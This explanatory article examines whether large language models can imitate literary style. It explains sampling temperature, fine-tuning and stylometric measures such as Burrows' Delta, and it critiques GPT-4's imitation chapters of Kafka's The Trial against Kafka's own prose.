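# Can large language models match human literary style? Imitations of Kafka and other authors, and the flatness of generated prose

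## What style is, how a language model writes, and how likeness is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them for stories, sometimes in the style of a particular writer, such as Franz Kafka, Virginia Woolf or a living novelist who may object. When people don't ask for a particular style, the stories tend to be similar, and critics often call them flat. Researchers have begun to use word counts, trained classifiers and panels of readers to study how close the imitations come and why the ordinary prose is flat. The answers depend a good deal on how they define and measure style.

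### Style and subject matter

Literary style is the recurring choices of wording, sentence form, rhythm and narrative stance that mark a writer. Subject matter is what the writer writes about. Rewriting a sentence pulls the two apart. Start from "The clerk arrived late and found a stranger at his desk." A writer fond of short words and loose joins might put it like this:

> The clerk came in at ten and there was a man at his desk and nobody looked up.

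A writer who likes long, qualified sentences might prefer this:

> Although the clerk was only an hour late, and could have accounted for the hour to anyone who cared to ask, he found a stranger sitting at his desk, a circumstance to which the others, so far as he could judge from the doorway, attached no importance.

Both versions describe the same event. The short one has 18 words, joins its clauses with "and", and doesn't describe the clerk's thoughts. The long one has 47 words, opens with a concession, and gives only what the clerk could make out from the doorway, so the grammar conveys his unease. Anyone who knew both writers could tell who wrote which from these differences in style.

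Style and content can't be fully separated. The long version needed an excuse for the lost hour and some colleagues to ignore it, because a sentence of that shape needs things to qualify. Genre and theme can also shape a text's style, just as its author can, as Herrmann, van Dalen-Oskam and Schöch (2015) point out in *Revisiting Style, a Key Concept in Literary Studies*. The distinction still matters a lot in judging imitations, because a story that borrows Kafka's plot about a man who wakes up as an insect may have none of his style, and a story about a dental appointment could have plenty of it.

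Herrmann and colleagues reviewed German, Dutch and French scholarship since 1945 and found six recurring ideas of what style is: an artistic value that the reader feels, the overall shape of a single work, the expression of an author's individuality, a choice among ways of saying roughly the same thing, a departure from some norm, and any property of a text that a computer can measure. They propose a deliberately broad definition in which style is a property of texts, made up of formal features that a scholar can observe by counting or by close reading. These features range from single characters to narrative perspective. They concede that metaphor and irony remain hard to identify automatically.

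If style is a set of features, then a program that reproduces those features has reproduced the style, and we can check whether it has. Some scholars, including the literary theorist Laurent Jenny, hold that a writer's style is singular in a way that resists every category. On that view, no set of counts could settle whether a machine has matched it. Anyone who wants to run a test therefore has to treat style as a set of features, at least for the purpose of the test.

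A pastiche is a text deliberately written in another author's style. Marcel Proust retold one newspaper scandal, a swindler's claim that he could manufacture diamonds, in the manner of Balzac, Flaubert and several others, changing the style while keeping the subject the same. Default prose is what a chatbot writes when nobody asks for a particular style. People complain that it is flat, meaning that it varies little from text to text, relies on stock phrases and plots, and shows few choices that could identify a particular writer. Flat prose still has a style in Herrmann and colleagues' sense, since every text has one. A reader may even recognise it as a machine's, but could not name a person who writes that way.

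### How a model produces a sentence

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's simplified example, which has a vocabulary of four, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next token. A story of two thousand words takes a few thousand such draws. Recent models can also write notes or a draft before the final answer, but they produce these in the same way.

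The probabilities start life as raw scores, one per token, called logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Before it does so, the program can divide every score by a number called the temperature, written τ:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. A lower one exaggerates the lead of the likeliest token, and a higher one evens things out. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the four tokens above:

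| Next token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

If the program always picks the most likely token, the text is generic and often repetitive. Sampling from the full distribution produces weird sentences, because each odd token is improbable but there are so many of them that one turns up fairly often. In practice, people use a method between these two.

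The words that mark a writer's style are often not the most likely ones at that point in the sentence, so a low temperature tends to remove them. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy because it makes all the unlikely words more probable, whether they are apt or absurd. This can make prose stranger, but it can't steer it towards Kafka's style in particular. Doing that requires changing either the text the model is given or the model itself.

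A language model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the correct tokens get more probability next time. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so it is very small if that probability was 0.9 and large if it was near zero. The result is a base model, which, given the first page of a detective novel, will produce something like a second page.

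A base model is awkward to use because it continues text and hasn't been trained specifically to answer requests, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference training, they use pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and adjust the weights to make the better one more likely. Jurafsky and Martin list a last stage, in which the model is trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

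Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term post-training for everything that follows pretraining. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a form of preference training that uses the ratings to build a separate scoring model, called a reward model, and then tunes the language model to score well. Other methods skip the scoring model and adjust the language model directly from the pairs.

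This training produces a chat model, the only kind of model most people have used. When asked for a story, a chat model writes in whatever style its training has made most probable. Preference training is a leading suspected cause of that style's flatness. A test of "AI writing" that uses a chat model may therefore reveal little about what the underlying base model could do.

### The name, the sample and the extra training

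There are three ways to make a model write like a given author, and they work by different mechanisms.

The simplest way to ask a model for an author's style is to name the author, as in "Write a story in the style of Franz Kafka." The model then bases its predictions on text that includes the name, so tokens that tended to accompany the name in training become more probable. But the name accompanies encyclopedia entries, student essays, and casual uses of "Kafkaesque" as well as Kafka's own writing, so the name alone doesn't separate his writing from writing about him.

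Another way is to put some of the author's writing into the request and ask for more of the same. Researchers call a request with examples few-shot prompting, and a request without them zero-shot prompting. Neither changes the model's weights, and the examples affect the output only while they remain in its input. Models can now take in tens or hundreds of thousands of words at once, so a whole novella fits. Jurafsky and Martin caution that examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format, that each additional one helps less, and that too many can tie the model to the exact examples. They have in mind tasks such as answering quiz questions, which differ from writing fiction, but the last caution probably applies to fiction too. A model might reuse the names, rooms and phrases of the sample without picking up its sentence habits.

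The third way, fine-tuning, changes the model itself. A developer resumes training on the author's books, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights as it corrects the model's predictions of each next token. One author's books are a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data. Jurafsky and Martin mention that Llama 3.1 405B trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a long novel has perhaps two hundred thousand. The extra training therefore teaches the model little English, but shifts it toward one of the many ways it can already write. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has released the weights. A closed model can be fine-tuned only if the company offers the service. Fine-tuning also brings a risk of verbatim recall, in which the model reproduces text from its training word for word, so what looks like a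 successful imitation may be a quotation.

### Burrows' Delta

Stylometry is the measurement of style by counting. Its classic case is *The Federalist Papers*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pseudonym in 1787 and 1788. Hamilton and Madison later made conflicting claims about who wrote some of them. Laramée (2018), in a tutorial for historians, uses the case to show why obvious measures can fail. In the papers of known authorship, Hamilton's sentences average 34.59 words and Madison's 34.55, so sentence length does not separate them. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace had more success with common words such as "may", "also" and "an", and assigned the disputed papers to Madison.

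Articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which linguists call function words, suit this job because writers use them largely without thinking and need them whatever the topic. Laramée adds that they are very hard for a forger to copy. That is true for a human, who has to watch every "of" while also telling a story. But a language model computes a probability for each "of" anyway, so there's no reason to assume it has the same difficulty.

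John Burrows proposed the measure now known as Burrows' Delta in 2002. It gives a distance between two texts, and a smaller number means a closer match. The researcher assembles a reference collection by a range of authors and picks out its *n* most frequent words. For each word $i$, the researcher computes the mean frequency $\mu_i$ across the collection and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which expresses how much the frequency usually varies. The frequency $f_i$ in any one text then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which that text lies above or below the mean:

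$$z_i = \frac{f_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of texts $A$ and $B$:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A) - z_i(B)\right|$$

Here is the calculation for three words, though real studies use far more. All the figures are invented. Frequencies are percentages of all the words in a text, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Collection mean | Standard deviation | The author | A pastiche | Default prose |
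|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 (1.0) | 5.25 (0.5) | 4.5 (−1.0) |
| and | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 (−1.5) | 2.8 (−0.5) | 3.2 (0.5) |
| but | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 (2.0) | 0.55 (0.5) | 0.45 (−0.5) |

The z-scores of the author and the pastiche differ by 0.5 for "the", 1.0 for "and" and 1.5 for "but". These differences add up to 3.0, and dividing by the three words gives a Delta of 1.0. The differences between the author and the default prose are 2.0, 2.0 and 2.5, which give a Delta of about 2.17. On these made-up numbers, the pastiche is closer to the author than the default prose is, but it has moved only part of the way toward the author.

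Of the three words, "but" shows the smallest gap between the author and the pastiche, just 0.15 percentage points, yet it contributes most to the distance because writers in the collection hardly vary in their use of it. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) sets out the algebra. Subtracting one z-score from another cancels the mean and leaves the gap in frequency divided by the standard deviation, so words with a small spread count for more. The paper also breaks a Delta score down word by word, as in the example. The attraction of Delta over more powerful methods is that a critic can see which words are responsible for the score and go back to the page to look at them.

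A Delta of 1.0 means nothing by itself, because the standard deviations come from the reference collection, and scores from studies that used different collections can't sensibly be compared. Delta also always produces a nearest candidate, however thin the margin. Laramée tests it on *Federalist* 64, which Jay wrote, using the 30 most frequent words. Jay is the closest match at 1.535, but the group of papers disputed between Hamilton and Madison is at 1.537. For imitations, the sensible benchmark is the distance between two genuine works by the same author. If a pastiche is as close to *The Trial* as *The Castle* is, it matches Kafka as well as Delta can measure.

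The researcher must also decide how many words to count. Laramée calls this something of a dark art, with suggestions in the literature running from 100 to 1,000, and says that a test provides no meaningful evidence if a small change in the number changes the answer. No variant of the formula works best on every collection. Pronin and Kazartsev discuss several, including Cosine Delta, which compares the direction, but not the size, of two texts' deviations from the average.

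### Classifiers, readers and detectors

Delta gives every word on its list equal weight, whereas an authorship classifier learns from examples which features matter. The researcher labels passages by known authors and runs a learning algorithm that looks for the combination of features that best separates the labels. The trained classifier can then assign a new passage to one of those authors. Stamatatos (2009) describes the typical problem as assigning a text of unknown authorship to one of a set of candidates, given samples of each candidate's writing. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) applies both Delta and a classifier called a support vector machine to the disputed novel. According to a survey summarised in *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), classifiers have broadly solved the problem when the list of candidates is fixed and there is plenty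 of text.

A classifier that must assign every text to an author on a fixed list can mislead studies of imitation. Suppose a researcher trains one on Kafka, Woolf and Proust and then gives it a model's story about a land surveyor. It may label the story as Kafka's because the story resembles his work, or only because it resembles Woolf's and Proust's even less. Adding the same model's default prose to the list makes the test much harder and much more informative.

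Readers can judge qualities that nobody knows how to count. In a blind paired comparison, a person and a model write to the same brief, the researcher removes the names and shuffles the order, and a reader picks the passage that is better written or closer to the target author, often with a genuine sample alongside. Researchers call closeness to the author's own writing stylistic fidelity. Some studies use expert readers with graduate training in creative writing, and others recruit lay readers online. Quality and fidelity should be judged separately, because a reader can reasonably find the machine's passage less like Kafka and enjoy it more. The result also depends on the human opponent, since a weak student pastiche is easier to beat than a good one.

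Studies of this sort often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. In an invented example, readers pick the machine's passage in 60 of 100 pairs when the model has been fine-tuned, and in 20 of 100 when it has only the author's name to go on. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and 20/80, or 0.25, so the odds ratio is 6. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Readers picked the fine-tuned model's passages three times as often, but it is easy to misread the ratio as meaning six times as often. The ratio also depends on which odds a study puts in the denominator. If it divides the machine's odds by the human's odds in the same set of pairs, 60 wins in 100 gives 1.5 divided by 0.67, or 2.25, which makes a modest preference look much larger.

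AI detectors are programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Many are classifiers that developers train on human and machine writing. Others use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, on the theory that machines favour predictable words. A detector can provide evidence about flatness, because it picks up differences between a model's default prose and human prose. It provides almost no evidence about likeness to an author, because a text could pass as human and sound nothing like Kafka. A detector can also fail on models newer than those in its training data, and it can flag a human writer whose prose is plain and regular.

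### Topic, length, translation and machine graders

Function words depend less on topic than nouns do, but topic still affects them. A first-person story is full of "I" and "my" whoever writes it, and a story with no women in it will have very little "she". That is why *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* removes pronouns from the word list and drops words that appear in too few of the texts. The effect of genre is harder to remove. A researcher who compares Kafka's novels with a machine's very short stories may measure the difference between the two forms instead of a difference in style. The safest design is to request imitations on subjects the author never wrote about and compare them with the author's genuine work in the same form.

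Text length is a harder problem. Eder (2015), in *Does size matter?*, found that Delta needs at least about 2,500 words for stable attributions in Latin prose and about 5,000 in most other cases, including English and German novels. Switching to other methods hardly changed the minimum. Eder's *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017) drew increasingly long random samples of words from each of 100 English novels and counted how often the program's attribution was correct. For many novels, such as Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, fewer than 2,000 words were enough. For a few, including Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona*, no sample length produced a correct attribution.

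For such cases, Eder suggests running 100 samples, squaring the share $p_i$ that goes to each candidate author, and adding up the squares. The total is 1 if every sample points to the same author and 0.5 if the samples split evenly between two. A low total suggests that the verdict is unreliable. This check matters for machine fiction because a typical story is about a thousand words long, and the excerpts that researchers show to readers can be even shorter. Pooling many imitations provides enough text, but the score then describes their average style, which can be close to Kafka's even when no single story is.

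Kafka raises a further difficulty because he wrote in German and most English readers know him through translators. In *The Invisible Translator Revisited* (2019), Hoover tested what survives of an author in translation, using English versions of Chekhov, Dostoevsky, Gogol, Tolstoy and Turgenev. Hoover trained classifiers on some translators' versions and tested them on other works by the same authors, translated by different people. The better classifier still named the right author in 87.6% of trials, even though the translators had replaced nearly every word.

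Translators leave traces in the text. When Hoover designed the test so that the original author gave no clue to the translator, the better classifier identified the translator in 93.9% of trials. Constance Garnett wrote "till" where Richard Pevear and Larissa Volokhonsky, who also used far more contractions, wrote "until". Kafka's style in English is therefore partly the translator's, and a model trained on several translations may produce a blend that matches none of them. A researcher can avoid some of this by working in German, or by using a single translator's versions and naming the translator.

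Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use one language model to grade another's imitations. The grader may be consistent and cheap but still err in the same direction as the writer, because both models were trained on much the same text, including many essays that equate Kafka with gloomy corridors and faceless officials. If the writing model supplies corridors and officials, the grading model is likely to recognise them as Kafka and give a high mark, which will look like independent confirmation. A grader may also favour prose that resembles its own. Using a grader from a different company helps less than one would hope, because the companies share so much training text. A better check is to have people who have read some Kafka grade a portion of the same passages and see whether their marks agree with the model's.

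## Imitating Kafka from his name alone

People have used computers to imitate Kafka since 1959, when the first program borrowed his nouns. In 2021 a journalist had a language model continue his sentences, and in 2023 an anonymous group had a chat model write new chapters for *The Trial*. Each attempt reads more smoothly than the one before it, but that doesn't make it more like Kafka's writing. The 2023 chapters may draw more on his reputation than on his books.

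### Sixteen nouns from *The Castle*

Theo Lutz was a mathematics student in Stuttgart, writing a thesis on electrical networks using the university's Zuse Z22 computer. According to *As a Hobby at First* (Bernhart, 2020), he had the idea in his spare time that if statistical methods could analyse texts, they could also produce them. *Theo Lutz* (Engstler, 2022) dates the resulting program to July 1959. Christopher Strachey's program for writing love letters came earlier, though critics long considered the output of Lutz's program the first computer-generated literature.

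In *Stochastic texts*, Lutz (1959) describes a program that used sixteen nouns and sixteen adjectives from Kafka's *The Castle* to write sentences, among them "count", "stranger", "village", "late" and "angry". It randomly picked a noun, an adjective and one of four openings ("a", "every", "no" or "not every"), put "is" before the adjective, and printed the sentence on a teleprinter. It then made a second sentence in the same way. Five times in eight it separated the two with a full stop, and otherwise it joined them with "and", "or" or "therefore".

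These ingredients allow 1,024 different sentences and about 4.2 million pairs. The machine made roughly fifty pairs, and Lutz printed 35. In English translation the text begins "NOT EVERY LOOK IS NEAR. NO VILLAGE IS LATE." A later line reads "NO COUNT IS QUIET THEREFORE NOT EVERY CHURCH IS ANGRY." The text is somewhat menacing, though most of the menace comes from the reader's interpretation. The machine was equally likely to pick any noun, and "castle" and "table" each appear five times.

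Schlesinger (2020), in *Kafka stochastisch*, points out that only the vocabulary comes from *The Castle*, and that Lutz never explained how he chose it. The sentence pattern, "X is Y", comes from formal logic and implies plain knowledge, which becomes doubtful in the novel. So the program took some of Kafka's wording and none of his sentence form, rhythm or narrative stance. Lutz wasn't really trying to imitate those. According to Bernhart, Lutz first wanted artificial texts to compare with natural ones.

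Lutz also suggested improving the program by storing a table of how probable each adjective is after each noun and letting the machine print only the more probable combinations. If another program then raised the probabilities behind the sentences that turned out to be meaningful, the machine would have "learned" in a certain way. A language model does something related on a much larger scale, with probabilities that depend on all the preceding text, not just one noun.

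### A longer ending for *The Metamorphosis*

Stephen Marche, a journalist and experimental novelist, wrote in *The New Yorker* in April 2021 about Sudowrite, a writing program that then ran on a modified version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Marche gave it passages of various lengths from *The Metamorphosis*, Kafka's story about a salesman, Gregor Samsa, who wakes up as an insect, and Sudowrite continued each one. This is imitation from a sample rather than from a name, though GPT-3's training data very probably included the story.

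Jake Fraser, a scholar of German literature, examined the results in *Kafkaesque Algorithms* (2025). In one fragment, Gregor remembers "the bugs his father used to bring to him" when he was small. In the other, which continues the story's ending, "Mr. Samsa" thinks at length about the family's move to a new flat. Marche was impressed and wrote that "Brute computational power is why Sudowrite can write like Kafka". He also concluded that "literary style is an algorithm, a complex series of instructions", too long for a human mind to hold.

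Fraser doubts that a model could learn much about an author from such short samples, but credits the fragments with one subtle success. Kafka's narrator stays so close to Gregor's point of view that he calls Gregor's parents "the father" and "the mother." After Gregor dies they become "Mr. and Mrs. Samsa," because the narrator no longer sees them through their son's eyes. Both fragments follow this change, which a human writing a hurried pastiche might well miss.

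The last pages of the story already use "Mr. Samsa", so GPT-3 may simply have repeated the name from the text it was asked to continue. That was still a correct choice, and a reader would have noticed a wrong one, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 had any general grasp of Kafka's point of view. Marche also tried a number of passages, so readers probably saw a selection. The childhood bugs are a weak invention because they give Gregor's transformation a neat origin in his past, while Kafka gives no cause for it.

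### Three missing chapters of *The Trial*

Kafka left *The Trial* unfinished and in pieces, which his friend Max Brod arranged into a novel after Kafka's death. In spring 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, an anonymous group published three "missing chapters" online, written by GPT-4. The Kafka AI Project's *Franz Kafka's The Trial* gives a reading order that places them between Kafka's own chapters. It doesn't include the prompts, so nobody outside the group knows whether GPT-4 received one line naming Kafka or pages of instructions.

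The model seems to have worked from a general idea of the novel rather than from its text. The site's summaries of Kafka's chapters also look machine-written, and the summary of the visit to the court offices has K. witness "the brutal treatment of a young boy", which happens nowhere in the book. GPT-4's third chapter opens with K. leaving the cathedral, but readers are meant to read it after chapter nine, while the reading order puts the cathedral scene in chapter seven.

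Fraser discusses that third chapter, "The Labyrinth of Bureaucracy". K. has just heard a priest tell the parable of a man who waits all his life at the door of the law. K. walks out into streets that turn into corridors and meets a series of exhausted people who tell him the court is a maze. Finally he opens a carved door, finds a round chamber full of faceless officials, and demands the truth.

Fraser calls the adjectives didactic, meaning that they instruct the reader how to feel about a thing before it has done anything. The city has "an uncanny, dreamlike quality" and the bureaucracy is "labyrinthine". Across the three chapters, "enigmatic" describes a court, a trial, a cloud, a door, a force and a man in a dark coat. Kafka opens his novel with a strange situation but uses no word that labels it strange. He writes that someone must have slandered Josef K., because one morning, though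 he had done nothing wrong, he found himself under arrest.

The metaphors are ones anybody would think of. K.'s trial hangs over him "like a dark cloud", officials whisper "like a sinister chorus", and isolation settles "like a shroud". Six paragraphs of the third chapter begin with an "As" clause, such as "As he ventured deeper into the maze". "Labyrinth" or "labyrinthine" appears more than twenty times.

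The officials in the second chapter are perhaps the furthest from Kafka. K. asks one who is in charge, and the man replies, "We are all cogs in a vast machine". A colleague calls them all "pawns in the court's game". A critic might write these lines about *The Trial*, but Kafka's own insiders talk at great length about practicalities. The painter Titorelli, for instance, leaves K. worse off with a detailed and reasonable explanation of the different kinds of acquittal, which judges he would have to visit for each, and how soon the court might arrest him again.

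In the ending, K. tells the assembled officials that he will "no longer be a pawn" in their game. A few lines later the narrator contradicts this speech by saying there were "no stirring proclamations to be made". Possibly someone asked GPT-4 for a different ending and pasted it in. K. is suddenly back in his flat, where he understands that the labyrinth was "a journey through the recesses of his own mind", where his trial has already taken place. He feels a "peculiar sense of liberation" and goes to bed, with "no knock at the door".

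In Kafka's next and final chapter, two men in frock coats call for K., walk him to a quarry and stab him to death, "like a dog". Fraser objects that if the trial took place in K.'s mind, it is hard to see where these men came from. Fořt, in *Completeness and Coherence of Kafka's Worlds*, analyses how missing and distorted information builds the worlds of *The Trial* and *The Castle*. A chapter that supplies the missing information just before the end therefore also removes part of what the novel is made of.

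### Kafka and the Kafkaesque

Fraser thinks the passage obviously comes from the clichés about Kafka that people call "Kafkaesque", not from Kafka himself. A dictionary definition of the German word amounts to "complicated, confusing, and threatening", and Lohmeyer and Schüßler (2025) note in *Kafka and Organization Studies* that scholars of organisations associate it with dysfunctional bureaucracy. Both meanings describe situations, such as dealing with a tax office, so the word carries almost no information about how Kafka wrote.

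A model trains on Kafka's own writing, but also on what his readers have written about him and what others have written about those readers. Fraser thinks this commentary outweighs the books, so a model that continues a text headed "Kafka" will tend to produce "how people tend to write about Kafka". Fraser sees a similar problem in film adaptations and quotes the critic Oliver Jahraus, who says they stray furthest from Kafka when they try to show the Kafkaesque.

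The project's site offers some support that Fraser doesn't mention, because its plot summaries and its fiction share a vocabulary. In the summaries, a legal system has "ensnared" K., who walks through "labyrinthine corridors". In the fiction, a "labyrinthine bureaucracy" has "ensnared" him. GPT-4 seems to have used the language of study guides for both.

But the same chapters contain a lot of material with no connection to Kafka or his critics. K.'s heart pounds on three occasions, a chill runs down his spine, and he spends much of the first chapter fleeing a stranger through dark alleys, like the hero of a thriller. These details look like a chat model's default prose and would probably turn up in GPT-4 stories on other subjects too. Fraser's account therefore explains the labyrinths better than the flatness. Asking the same model for chapters in the style of several other authors would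 help to separate the two, since the labyrinths ought to disappear while the default details remain.

Fraser concludes that the project may have been satire, in which people who overuse "Kafkaesque" get their own phrases back from a machine that learned from them. Fraser found that nearly all the project's publicity was bland and apparently machine-written, except for a reply on Reddit. A user there asked whether an AI Kafka meant that the overuse of "Kafkaesque" was coming full circle, and the project's account answered that this was "precisely why" it had picked Kafka.

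If so, the chapters are poor evidence of what GPT-4 could do in 2023, because a satirist would have kept the worst clichés and might even have asked for them. Fraser presents the passage as representative and only afterwards suggests the satire, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. The chapters do show that GPT-4 could produce such phrases fluently, but not that it couldn't do better. The critic judging the text also already knew that a machine had written it.

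### How "nobody" becomes somebody

Fraser describes three features of Kafka's prose that an imitation would need. The prose is open-ended, in that its direction seems to emerge as it goes on. It is recursive, in that each sentence takes up the previous one and changes it. It is also reflexive, in that a sentence about the fictional world can often be read as being about writing too.

Fraser's main example is "The Excursion into the Mountains", a paragraph-long piece in Kafka's first book, which came out in 1912. It has no court, no office and no labyrinth, so anything Kafkan in it has to come from the style. Someone complains, apparently to himself, that he doesn't know something and that nobody is coming. He never says what he doesn't know. The word *niemand*, "nobody", occurs ten times in one form or another, and it slowly changes its nature:

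| Kafka's words | Plain English | What has happened to "nobody" |
|---|---|---|
| Wenn niemand kommt | If nobody comes | An ordinary pronoun, meaning that no one is there |
| niemand aber will mir helfen | but nobody wants to help me | Still a pronoun, though it is now possible to hear a Nobody who wants to help |
| Lauter niemand | Nothing but nobody | *Lauter* usually introduces things or people in quantity, so the absence has become a crowd |
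| einer Gesellschaft von lauter Niemand | a party of nothing but Nobody | A capital letter, which in German marks a noun |
| diese Niemand | these Nobodies | A plural, with arms and feet |

By the end, the Nobodies are wearing tailcoats and have linked arms, the wind is blowing through the gaps between them, and it is a wonder that the whole party isn't singing. Kafka has gradually turned a complaint about loneliness into a cheerful outing, mostly through grammar. The speaker first says that he would like to go on an excursion with such a company. Two sentences later he is describing in the present tense how they jostle one another, as though they had already arrived.

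*Lauter* contains a pun as well. It can also be a form of the adjective *laut*, "loud", so the phrase that means "nothing but nobody" can mean "a loud Nobody". The speaker opens by crying out "without a sound", which Fraser takes as a description of writing, speech that makes no noise. Fraser extends this reading to the end, where the figures in tailcoats are black letters on a white page, with their limbs linked and small gaps between them, and the song they don't quite sing returns to the soundless cry.

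Anyone can check the recursion and the shift of tense in the German. The letters in tailcoats are a clever interpretation, and Kafka wrote about writing constantly, but a reader could reject it and still accept the rest. Fraser has also chosen a piece that suits the argument. He supports it with another from the same book, "Wish to be a Red Indian", where the same method runs backwards. A rider on a galloping horse loses his spurs, "for there were no spurs", then his reins, and at last the horse's neck and head. A late fragment called "A Delicate Task" also fits. In it, a figure crosses a crumbling beam and has to scrape together the ground he will walk on. Three short pieces don't establish how often Kafka's novels work like this, though critics have remarked on the spiral movement of his prose since Brod.

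Both texts repeat one word many times, "labyrinth" in GPT-4's chapter and "nobody" in Kafka's text. The labyrinth changes once, from a place into "a state of mind", because a gaunt man with a haunted expression announces it. The word then keeps recurring in its new sense until K. falls asleep. Kafka never announces that "nobody" has become somebody, and leaves the reader to notice it, possibly a sentence late.

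A language model's token-by-token writing closely matches the definition of recursion that Fraser uses, in which a system's output becomes its next input. In that sense, GPT-4 is more recursive than Kafka was. But this procedure doesn't push the model to make the previous sentence its subject. The model can use the previous sentence just to stay on topic, and in these chapters it mostly does.

Fraser's remaining complaint, that the machine-made Kafka contains no reference to writing, is slightly overstated. The GPT-4 chapters are full of documents, decrees and rustling paper, and K. spends his nights reading legal texts. But the paperwork is only background, and nobody writes anything. Kafka's K. plans to submit a written account of his whole life to the court, and the size of the task overwhelms him.

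### Counting the small words

Some of Kafka's habits show up in word counts. Herrmann (2017), in *In a test bed with Kafka*, compared seven samples of his prose with 67 by other authors writing in German, about 5.9 million words in all. A version of Burrows' Delta using 800 to 1,500 common words grouped Kafka's samples together, at some distance from the rest, which agrees with critics who say that nobody else of his generation wrote like him. Surprisingly, his nearest neighbours included the realist novelist Theodor Fontane, the adventure writer Friedrich Gerstäcker and two authors of children's books, one of them Johanna Spyri, who wrote *Heidi*. Herrmann warns that the neighbours change with the settings. But the result fits the common view that Kafka achieved his strange effects with the ordinary means of realistic storytelling, and GPT-4's shadows and chills belong to another tradition.

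Delta in this form doesn't show which words make the difference. Herrmann listed the 100 words Kafka uses most disproportionately often compared with the other authors, and did the same for four of his contemporaries. She classed 27 of Kafka's 100 as "modal words", small words that qualify a statement, such as *vielleicht* ("perhaps"), *allerdings* ("admittedly") and *aber* ("but"). The figure was 13 for Peter Altenberg, 12 for Arthur Schnitzler, 7 for Gustav Meyrink and 1 for Georg Trakl. Herrmann grouped the words by hand, and genre explains some of the gap, since Trakl wrote poems and Schnitzler plays. Kafka's figure was 24 in a comparison with a much larger collection of 134 million words, which suggests the finding is fairly robust.

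Two of these words, *ja* and *doch*, are hard to translate into English. A speaker uses *ja* to signal that the listener already knows something, and *doch* to signal that the listener ought to know it but seems to have forgotten. Herrmann examined both in *The Judgment*, a story in which a father and son argue and the father sentences the son to death by drowning. The two men keep appealing to knowledge they don't share, so their conversation lacks common ground even though each sentence is ordinary spoken German. Neither an English imitation nor an English translation can do this with the same words.

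*Kafka's Literary Style* (2025) reports that the average sentence length in the works Kafka himself published ranges from 9 to 34 words depending on the piece, so contrary to popular belief, long winding sentences are not a constant of his style. The paper also counts his uses of the first subjunctive, a German verb form with no English equivalent that lets a speaker report what someone else said without vouching for it. It occurs about 5.8 times per thousand words in *The Castle*, 4.8 in *The Trial* and 2.4 in the shorter stories. An imitator would therefore have to choose which of Kafka's works to follow.

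The same paper describes a classifier trained to distinguish Kafka's published prose from Max Brod's fiction. It attributed 94% of 1,545 passages from Brod's edition of Kafka to Kafka. This is easier than it sounds because there were only two candidates, but the result suggests that Brod's editing left Kafka's verbal habits largely intact. The classifier also gave a 99.998% probability that Kafka wrote the opening paragraph of *The Castle*, in which Brod had changed the tense of one verb. Scholars think that change alters the narrator's whole position, so an imitation could likewise pass such a test and get the narrator wrong.

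GPT-4 successfully imitates Kafka's frequent use of "as if", a habit earlier scholars had noticed. *The Trial* ends with such a phrase, when it seems as if K.'s shame will outlive him, and the comparison leaves the reader with something unresolved. But when GPT-4 writes that it was "as if the very essence of the court had bled" into the world, it only repeats that the court is everywhere. *Kafka's Literary Style* describes a tension in his prose between clear language and elusive meaning, whereas GPT-4's chapters have cloudy language and an obvious meaning.

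English is therefore a poor language for testing how well a model imitates Kafka. Fraser lists the GPT-4 chapter's use of English among the proofs that Kafka didn't write it, but most people who read Kafka in English have never seen his German particles, such as *doch*, either. They could still fairly expect the plain reporting, the reasonable officials and the refusal to explain, which all survive in translation. GPT-4's chapters fail on these too. Testing how a model handles the particles and the subjunctive requires German output, for which Herrmann's word list would be a usable measure.

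### A model raised in Prague

Fraser allows that better training might fix the problem, and discusses a thought experiment by Kurt Beals, another scholar of German literature. In it, a model learns its German from the German-speaking Jewish milieu of Kafka's Prague. Its makers then fine-tune it towards the writers Kafka called his blood relatives, such as Kleist, Dostoevsky, Flaubert and Grillparzer, until it simulates his prose perfectly. The word "Kafkaesque" would not appear in its training data.

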